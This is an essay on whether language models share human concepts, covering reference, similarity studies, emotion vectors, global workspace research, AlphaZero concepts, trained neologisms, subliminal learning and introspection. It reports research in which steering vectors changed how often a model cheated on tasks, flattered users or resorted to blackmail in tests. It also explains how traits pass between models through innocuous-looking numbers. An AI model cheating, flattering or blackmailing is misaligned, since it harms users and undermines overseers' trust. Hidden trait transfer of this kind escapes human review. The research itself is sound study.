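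*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that externalism doesn't directly imply that models' words refer, because a person can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature. Luke didn't need to know about Peano to refer to him, but he still meant to pass on what he had read about somebody, and this is the strongest objection to the comparison.

A library book about Peano refers to him although the library intends nothing. If a model is like a library, its words could refer to things because the words of the people it learned from did. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald have discussed a difficulty with this idea, which is that models can also introduce new names. Suppose a model helping to repair some software calls one fault "the Tuesday bug" and keeps using the name. Nobody had used that name before, so the model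 can't have inherited what it refers to.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with the hypothetical case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that he controls with his brainwaves. He learns to send messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the one about Peano. Most people would probably accept that he is talking about Peano. But Izzy is human, and we readily assume that he has wants and intentions. Someone who doubts that a model has intentions can accept that Izzy refers to Peano and still deny that the model does.

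Mandelkern and Linzen note that the octopus argument and the externalist argument also partly address different questions. Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn how words relate to the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words have that relation. Both arguments could be right, since Putnam could talk about elms without being able to pick one out. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly objects that inheritance explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses but leaves something underdescribed.

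A model may also have learned the same word from communities that use it differently. "Pavement", for example, means the path beside the road in Britain and often the road surface in America. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this could leave it unsettled what some of a model's words refer to, though they think the same happens with people on a smaller scale. The rest of the conversation will usually settle it.

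### Could a model's meanings be alien?

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also used externalism to argue that AI systems can refer. But they thought the usual externalist theories were too closely modelled on people. Kripke, for example, described a name as starting with a kind of baptism and then passing from speaker to speaker, each of whom intends to use it as the previous speaker did. Cappelen and Dever proposed removing whatever is peculiar to human beings from such theories and applying the more general versions to machines. On this view, something quite unlike a human intention might determine what a machine's states mean, and they might mean something we have no concept of.

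Suppose a bank has a program that labels loan applicants "high risk". The staff take the label to mean that the applicant probably won't repay. But the program learned from thousands of past loans, and the internal state that produces the label may respond to a combination of income, postcode and spending that no human word covers. We could take the label to mean "unlikely to repay", in which case it is sometimes wrong, or to mean that combination, in which case it is nearly always right.

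Mandelkern and Linzen's reply seems good for the words that a language model produces. The ordinary theories of human meaning may work well enough for them, because they are human words with a human history. Cappelen and Dever have a better case about the states inside a model. No speech community ever used the numbers in the middle of a network, so those numbers can't inherit a meaning the way "Peano" does. Something else has to fix what they are about, and it might be different from whatever fixes human meanings.

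But this is the same disjunction problem that arose with the network that reacted to dogs and to wolves in snow. Cappelen and Dever therefore need their more general theory to determine which states count as errors. They have shown that alien meanings are hard to rule out in principle, but that isn't evidence that any particular system has them.

### Roses, pasta and noodles

Similarity structure is easier to test. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500.

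The ratings covered 18 features of each word. Seven, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete the thing it names is, weren't directly about the senses or movement. Six were about how much people experience the thing through each sense, including sensations inside the body. Five were about how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the hands or mouth.

To set a fair standard, the researchers looked at how well individual people agreed with one another. This table shows the number of features on which they found no good evidence that a model agreed with people less than people did among themselves:

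| Model | Training | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also compared overall patterns of similarity between concepts. Roses and pasta may both score highly for smell, but pasta is more like noodles because it also looks and tastes like them. A model could get the smell ratings right and still misjudge which concepts pasta most resembles. The models again matched people best on the non-sensorimotor features. The OpenAI models did worst on movement, while the Google models did about equally badly on movement and the senses.

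Training on pictures seems to help. GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 for features more closely related to vision, and this relation explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, the figure was 26%. The newer models may have differed from the older ones in many other ways, but a general improvement wouldn't obviously favour visual features.

The task partly tested what models had learned about people. For excitement, for example, the models were asked how exciting "human beings think" each word is. Someone who has never played the trumpet could guess that it involves the mouth a good deal, so it is a little surprising that models did so poorly on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people rarely write about such things, and few people do mention that they used their hands to open a jar.

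### The odd one out

Another way to find a similarity structure is to show three objects and ask which is least like the other two. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such judgments about 1,854 objects from models, covering under half a per cent of the more than one billion possible sets of three. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also use images.

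A statistical method then gave each object a vector w that would predict the choices. For objects i, j and k, the probability that i and j go together is:

P(i, j) = exp(w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>) / [exp(w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>) + exp(w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>k</sub>) + exp(w<sub>j</sub> · w<sub>k</sub>)]

Suppose there are two dimensions, one for animals and one for kitchen things. A dog is (1.5, 0), a wolf is (1.4, 0) and a teapot is (0, 1.5). The dot product of the dog and the wolf is 2.1, and that of each other pair is 0, so the teapot should be the odd one out about 80% of the time.

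Du and colleagues needed 66 dimensions, many of which people can interpret, such as being an animal or having a fine pattern. The objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgments, and the structure of the models' representations also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The researchers concluded that these representations share fundamental similarities with ours but aren't identical.

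*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives a better idea of how close the match is. It used the representations of LLaMA3-70B, an open model, to predict which object people would pick as the odd one out in a set. People disagree about many of these sets, so even a very good predictor could be right only about 68% of the time, and the model scored below this. The model was at a disadvantage because the people had seen pictures of the objects.

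In October 2026, E, Du and colleagues reported in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* that newer models that handle images still had trouble predicting human choices. They tried to close the gap with three sizes of Qwen3-VL. For each set of objects, they removed one dimension at a time from the vectors to see which affected the human choice most. In the example of the dog and the wolf, removing the animal dimension would reduce the 80% to chance, one third. A language model then wrote an explanation based on the most important dimension, and the researchers trained Qwen3-VL on about 80,000 examples.

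On 453,642 new sets, the trained models agreed with people 56–57% of the time. If the 68% limit applies here too, this is about two-thirds of the way from chance to the limit. The largest model did hardly better than the smallest. The explanations may also have taught the models less about human thinking than the researchers hoped, because the people who made the choices never gave their reasons. Instead, a statistical method picked the reasons and a machine wrote them.

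### Robins, penguins and compression

Shani and colleagues studied differences within categories as well as between them. They tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. The models ranged from small, older ones such as BERT to versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with up to 72 billion adjustable numbers. They could not test GPT-5 or Claude because the method requires access to a model's vectors.

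For each model, a program sorted the vectors into as many groups as people use. The groups from each model's best layer scored about 0.55 against the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Size was not the main factor. One version of BERT scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger.

The models did much worse on typicality. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. This shows that typicality isn't represented simply as the distance between two vectors, though a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

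Shani and colleagues also asked how well people and models balance simple categories against detailed ones. They gave each way of grouping items a cost, where lower is better:

cost = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is the number of bits you learn about which item somebody means when they tell you its group. With eight items in two groups of four, it is 1 bit. It is 0 if all eight are in one group and 3 if each has its own. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β sets how much spread matters.

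The models' groups always scored better than the human categories on the study's measure. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour compression, while people keep untidy categories because these are more useful for flexible thinking. That may be true, but the result is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The program that made the models' groups works by reducing the spread within each group, which improves the score. The psychologists' lists don't come with vectors, and if the researchers used the models' vectors to measure the human categories, that also favoured the models. Models with better scores didn't tend to do better on a standard test of knowledge.

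### Asking and listing

What a model appears to know can depend a lot on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared similarity structures from three tasks: listing features, picking the odd one out and rating pairs. People's structures were much the same across all three. The model's pair ratings accounted for only 14–51% of the variation in the human structures, while its feature lists accounted for 78–89%.

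Newer models still show a gap of this sort. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, each model listed four properties or situations for each of 293 nouns. The researchers then counted how many answers concerned the senses and movement, feelings, social life, or mere association with other words.

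The models gave more word associations than people and mentioned feelings less. Across the nouns, the best correlation between a model and the human pattern was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. But when the researchers asked models to rate 751 nouns for qualities such as emotion and morality, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.76, against a human limit of about 0.89, and larger models did better.

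The human figures of 0.97 and 0.89 compare group averages, so one person's lists would also fall short of them. People also listed properties for the 293 nouns in German, while the models worked from English translations. A second experiment without this language mismatch gave a similar result: the best correlation was 0.33 for the models, against 0.91 for people. The models seem to have learned that people associate justice with feelings, but they mention feelings unprompted less often than people do.

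### Concepts that change what a model does

What a model says about a word might only show that it has memorised how people talk. Better evidence of a shared concept would be an internal state that appears in many different situations and changes the model's choices in roughly the way one would expect. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

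Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. To get a vector specific to each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions.

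The vectors responded to situations as well as words. The one for "afraid" was active when somebody wrote that a burglar was breaking in and their phone was nearly dead, although the message never mentioned fear. In another test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. The vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous, which would be hard to explain if they responded only to the wording.

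To see whether the vectors influenced choices, the researchers gave the model pairs of activities and asked which it would prefer. They used its choices to give each of 64 activities an Elo score, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to cheat elderly people out of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower.

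This could have been a coincidence of training, so for half of the activities, the researchers added a vector while the model read about them. Adding "blissful" raised the activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had won half its comparisons would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. The vectors also affected how often the model cheated on tasks, flattered users or resorted to blackmail in tests.

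The model has something that works like a concept of fear or hostility, and it does more than help the model define the words. But Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the model feels anything. A vector for fear responds to whatever fear matters at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. By contrast, a frightened man's fear is his own and stays with him when he changes the subject. The model can look back at earlier parts of the text to keep track of who feels what, but the researchers found no lasting activity that amounted to its own emotional state.

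### Words a model hasn't said

In July 2026, another Anthropic team reported a more general finding about how concepts work inside models. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), takes its idea from global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without our awareness. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that we can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can use.

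To look for something similar in a model, the researchers asked which words each internal state tends to make it say, now or later. They measured how a small change to a vector h at layer ℓ would change the vectors in the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand varied texts:

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>

Multiplying a vector by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and then scoring the vocabulary in the usual way gives a list of words. The averaging picks out words the model is ready to use in many contexts, rather than a word it is about to output in the current one.

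When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. But the lists included words about thoughts and consciousness, as well as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed these states, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

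They also trained a model to explain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lists, and removing the states behind them undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the model used the same representations to talk about honesty and to decide what to do.

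The finding is limited as evidence of shared concepts because the method describes every state with words from the model's vocabulary. It can therefore find only concepts that have a name, and mostly those that fit in a single token. If the model also reasoned with something like the bank program's nameless combination, the method would miss it or give it the nearest human label. The researchers also say that most of the model's representations lie outside the workspace.

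Both studies come from the company that built the model, though the workspace study had some outside scrutiny. The French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory it drew on, discussed the work with the team while it was in progress. Some of the later findings were partly a response to their questions, as they explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they point out that it lacks the loops of activity that the theory describes in the brain.

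### When the tests disagree

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, two identical models, one trained on texts from Earth and the other on matching texts from Twin Earth, would have the same similarity structure, but their word "water" would refer to different liquids.

The opposite can happen with a word like "juggling". A model may misjudge how much juggling involves the arms, and it has never juggled. But if its word refers at all, it refers to juggling, and the model may be able to tell a beginner what she is doing wrong. Somebody paralysed from birth could be in the same position. We wouldn't say that he had a different concept of juggling, just as we wouldn't say that a blind woman who reasons well about colour has no concept of red.

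For this reason, the gaps that Xu, Shani and Chlapanis found look to me more like differences in conception than differences in concept. People's conceptions also vary a lot, although the models' lists of properties are further from the human average than you'd expect a typical person's to be. This interpretation assumes that a model's words refer to things. If they don't, even a model that matched every human rating perfectly would lack our concept of water and have only something that works in a similar way.

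The studies of use may bear on that dispute. Mandelkern and Linzen left open whether a model can have even a slight, unspoken intention to use words as people do. Gurnee and colleagues found states that Claude can call up when instructed, keep active while it does something else, and reason with later. Such an intention would presumably need to be usable in all these ways. But it would also have to be about following people's use of a word, and nobody has yet shown that any of these states is about that.

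## What can people and artificial minds tell each other?

Language models learned most of their concepts from human writing, so people can discuss those concepts with them in ordinary words. A concept that a machine developed for itself is harder to share because no human word names it. Experts seem able to learn a few such concepts from examples, and researchers can coin words for others, though using a word is easier than understanding it. Experience is even harder to share. A model can produce any sentence about feelings that a person can, but so far we can learn very little from its sentences about whether it feels anything.

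### Learning chess from AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that it had learned to represent many concepts that human players use. Human data can't explain this agreement, although the rules of chess constrain a player far more tightly than the world constrains a mind.

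Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They treated a concept as a direction in the network, which they described with a vector v. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many ways the game might continue. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines it had considered. If z<sub>t</sub> is the list of numbers in one layer of the network after t moves, they wanted a v, mostly zeros, for which:

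v · z<sub>t</sub>(preferred) ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub>(worse)

Suppose the layer had only three numbers, and the preferred line gave (2, 5, 1) while a worse line gave (2, 1, 4). The vector (0, 1, 0) gives the lines scores of 5 and 1, so AlphaZero may have chosen the first line because of whatever the second number represents. The largest real layer had 16,384 numbers, and many vectors would fit a single comparison, so the researchers also compared lines that branched off later in the game.

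They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. If it learned no more than it did from random positions, they discarded the concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

To check for novelty, the researchers extracted the main directions in the network's representations of AlphaZero's games and of grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. But the test is based on what people play, so a plan that grandmasters know about but rarely dare to try might still count as new.

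Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

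The last score may contain a misprint. The published gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 out of 16, and *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gave scores of 38% and 44%. Either way, the four players together went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving just under half. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

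In one puzzle, White can bring a bishop to a good square at once. AlphaZero first puts it on a different square, lets a black pawn chase it away, and then moves it to the good one. The extra move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king so much that White can later sacrifice the queen. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

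Two more correct answers could easily be luck, and each player studied a different set of concepts. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, a control the researchers had used with the earlier version of AlphaZero, so the players may just have got used to looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely with players of this standard. They call the study a proof of concept.

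If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them much as Kuhn's historian learns "phlogiston", from how somebody else used them. They may still be unable to say what they learned, and the researchers' descriptions are admittedly rough. The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn quickly, so the study can't show whether AlphaZero has concepts that no human could ever learn, a possibility Nagel's argument would allow.

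### Coining words for machines

Chess players can discuss forks and pins briefly because those patterns have names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words of this kind. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept matches the nearest human one. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have been a reminder that what the unit tracked probably differed from what people mean by sentiment.

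To teach a model a new word, the researchers add a token that appears in no existing text and give it a starting vector, which may be random or copied from another word. They put the token in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each request x with an answer they want, y<sup>+</sup>, and one they don't, y<sup>−</sup>. A computer then looks for the vector e that makes this as small as possible:

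average of L(x, y<sup>+</sup>, y<sup>−</sup>; e)

L falls as the model comes to favour the wanted answer over the other one. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word. The model learns only from the answers, without a definition.

A word like this can convey a human concept to a machine. When the researchers asked Google's model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it usually guessed 5 or 7. Even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number chosen at random. Adding a word the researchers had trained to mean something like "varied" raised this chance substantially.

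They also tried to learn a concept from Gemma. They asked it to score its own answers, then used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to train a new word for whatever Gemma counts as good. When they used the word to ask for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they used it to ask for one that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.

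People can now ask Gemma for what it rates highly, but they still have to work out what the word means from the answers, like Quine's linguist with "gavagai". Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description in ordinary words might work instead, but they argue that such descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine, whereas somebody who has the word "house" can also say "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are useful, but it doesn't show that we need them to understand AI.

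In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word for each of seven features, such as brevity or flattery, then asked Gemma what the words meant. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model condensed the answers into an instruction, which the researchers gave Gemma in place of the word. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is that of the training examples.

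| Feature | New word | Instruction based on Gemma's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| Average | 92% | 83% |

This is impressive because nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. But an instruction can have the right effect without giving the right meaning. The instruction for wrong answers was to be unhelpful, reply with random words or characters, and include misspellings. A reader would probably not guess from this that the word just meant "incorrect". People had also chosen all seven features, so the results don't show that a model can explain a concept that people lack.

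One of Gemma's explanations worked on machines but made no sense to people. When asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to four. Both models come from Google, so similar training may have given them the same association. A person could also learn to use "lack" this way, but wouldn't know why it works.

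### Numbers that carry a taste for cats

People may not even notice what passes between two models. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes answers with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

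In Cloud's experiments, this worked only when teacher and student came from the same starting network. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises his team's explanation that learning to copy the teacher's outputs moves such a student's settings towards the teacher's.

A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose both models start with the same settings, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its love of cats. For a given prompt, let J describe how small changes in the settings affect the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If η is a small positive number, one step of training to reduce this difference changes the student's settings by:

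ηJ<sup>T</sup>JΔ

The dot product of this step with Δ shows whether the student is moving the teacher's way:

Δ · (ηJ<sup>T</sup>JΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, even if the prompt has nothing to do with cats. A student with different starting settings would have a different J, so the result could be negative. Teaching this way is a bit like sending someone a word by giving its page and line in a novel, which works only if you both own the same edition.

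In the cat experiment, the teacher's love of cats comes from an instruction, not from a change in its settings. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that such an instruction acts much like a vector added inside the network, and that the student learns a similar vector.

Some later results fit this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, in either direction. OLMo named cats 1.7% of the time after training on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen, compared with 1.5% before. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within the replies destroys the effect. The effect therefore probably doesn't come from a coded message about cats that a clever reader could decipher.

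However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that a trait can pass between models with different starting settings, training text, sizes and even architectures. It used models that developers hadn't yet turned into assistants, which may explain some of the disagreement. Having the same starting settings seems to help a trait pass between models, but may not be necessary.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained the student with LoRA, a shortcut that adjusts far fewer numbers inside the network. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, LoRA at rank 8 learns 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Even then, the effect depended heavily on context. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the researchers used the same opening instruction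 as in training. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer without LoRA.

It's also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student that names owls may have picked up the teacher's liking for owls or only the concept of an owl. Either way, the numbers aren't a private language in Wittgenstein's sense, because researchers can find out what the student acquired by asking it about animals.

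### Why it means little when a model says it is lonely

A language model learns the word "pain" from sentences that people wrote, many about their own pain, whereas Wittgenstein's child learns it when he is hurt. The model can learn when people say "I'm lonely", and what they tend to say next, without being lonely.

Suppose a model writes that it feels lonely when nobody talks to it. How much this should change our minds depends on how much likelier the sentence is if the model really has the feeling:

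odds after = odds before × P(sentence | lonely) / P(sentence | not lonely)

If training on human writing would lead to the sentence in either case, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. A denial hardly changes them either, because developers train their assistants in how to talk about themselves, and "I have no feelings" may reflect only that training. None of this shows that models feel nothing.

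People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, but the argument from analogy supports their reports. It gives much less support to the reports of a language model, which is built so differently. A model's report would be better evidence if researchers could show that it depended on the internal state it described and not just on how people talk.

### Can a model detect a planted thought?

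In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to test this for simpler states by planting a concept in a model. To plant the concept of bread, for instance, researchers make a vector for it by subtraction, like the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and add it to the model's activations while it works. Without mentioning bread, they tell the model that they may inject a "thought" and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20% of the time.

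In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The results depended on which layer of the network received the vector. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

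About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected, and "apple" was Llama's most common wrong guess too. We might expect a model with a dim idea of the concept to guess something close to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd without detecting what it is. They think the models get the concept right only because the added vector makes them more likely to talk about it.

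Two more experiments support this. In one, the researchers made it look as if the model had already said the injected word for no apparent reason. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. At one layer, for example, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. In the other, the researchers stopped adding the vector before Qwen began its answer, and Qwen named the concept correctly much less often.

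The evidence for detection itself has limits. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself, so the injection may only have made it readier to say yes to this kind of question. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on layers where the two rates differ. But at one of these layers, a strong injection still led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

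A "no" is also hard to interpret, because the models may detect more than they report. On trials where they denied noticing anything, their middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this signal.

These results make it harder to dismiss all of a model's self-reports as imitation. But a smoke alarm also detects a change without identifying what is burning, and people don't think it feels anything. The experiments test whether a model has access to an internal state, and that state may not feel like anything.

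### Describing an exotic mind

Murray Shanahan, a British computer scientist, thinks it is a mistake to imagine a machine's experience as a hidden fact behind its words. He takes his approach from Wittgenstein's later work, including the private language argument. We learned to talk about consciousness by living among people and animals, and in his view nothing about it is hidden in principle, though much may be hidden in practice. Divers who spend time with an octopus, for example, tend to start treating it as conscious without first settling on a theory of consciousness. For beings stranger than an octopus, Shanahan suggests asking whether we could arrange to meet them in a world we share, and how we would come to talk about them afterwards.

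This approach doesn't work well for current chatbots. They don't share our surroundings as an octopus does, and one model can carry on thousands of conversations at once and do nothing between messages. Shanahan has tried to imagine what time and selfhood could be like for such a system, and he thinks our language for consciousness can barely describe it.

Shanahan's approach works well for the octopus, which didn't learn its behaviour from us. But a chatbot learned to talk from human writing, so people might come to treat it as conscious merely because it sounds like them. Shanahan describes chatbots as playing roles. Someone who thinks that experience has a felt quality will also say that we could settle on a way of talking about the machine and still be wrong about it.

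The philosopher Helen Yetter-Chappell does think there is such a quality, and that we can't know an alien's, much as Nagel thought we can't know a bat's. But she argues in *Low-Res Consciousness* that we can still describe the structure of alien experience. She is especially interested in sparse experiences, which lack details that we might think every experience must have.

Her first example comes from human vision. When she looks straight ahead, a lavender water bottle at the edge of her view looks coloured, but not any particular colour. The eye has far fewer colour-sensitive cells away from its centre, and the brain pools their signals, so less detail gets through. Because her observation fits these facts, she concludes that the experience itself probably leaves out the exact shade.

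She applies the same reasoning to other creatures. A dog can tell which nostril a smell reached first, so a philosophical dog might think it inconceivable to smell something without smelling where it is, though people do this all the time. Similarly, we may be wrong to think that nobody could see a triangle without seeing it as equilateral, isosceles or scalene. We probably can't have or imagine that experience, but we can say what it would leave out.

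Yetter-Chappell thinks digital minds could have very sparse experiences. But her method can't show that they have any. It works best when a creature's reports agree with its physiology. She imagines one-eyed aliens who report a hole in their vision exactly where the optic nerve leaves the eye. We could reasonably believe them, partly because they have no obvious reason to report a hole that isn't there. A chatbot that calls the sky a deep, even blue is only repeating what people say. If it reported a gap that no human had described, and engineers then found a matching gap in how it processes images, that would be better evidence about the structure of its experience, if it has any.
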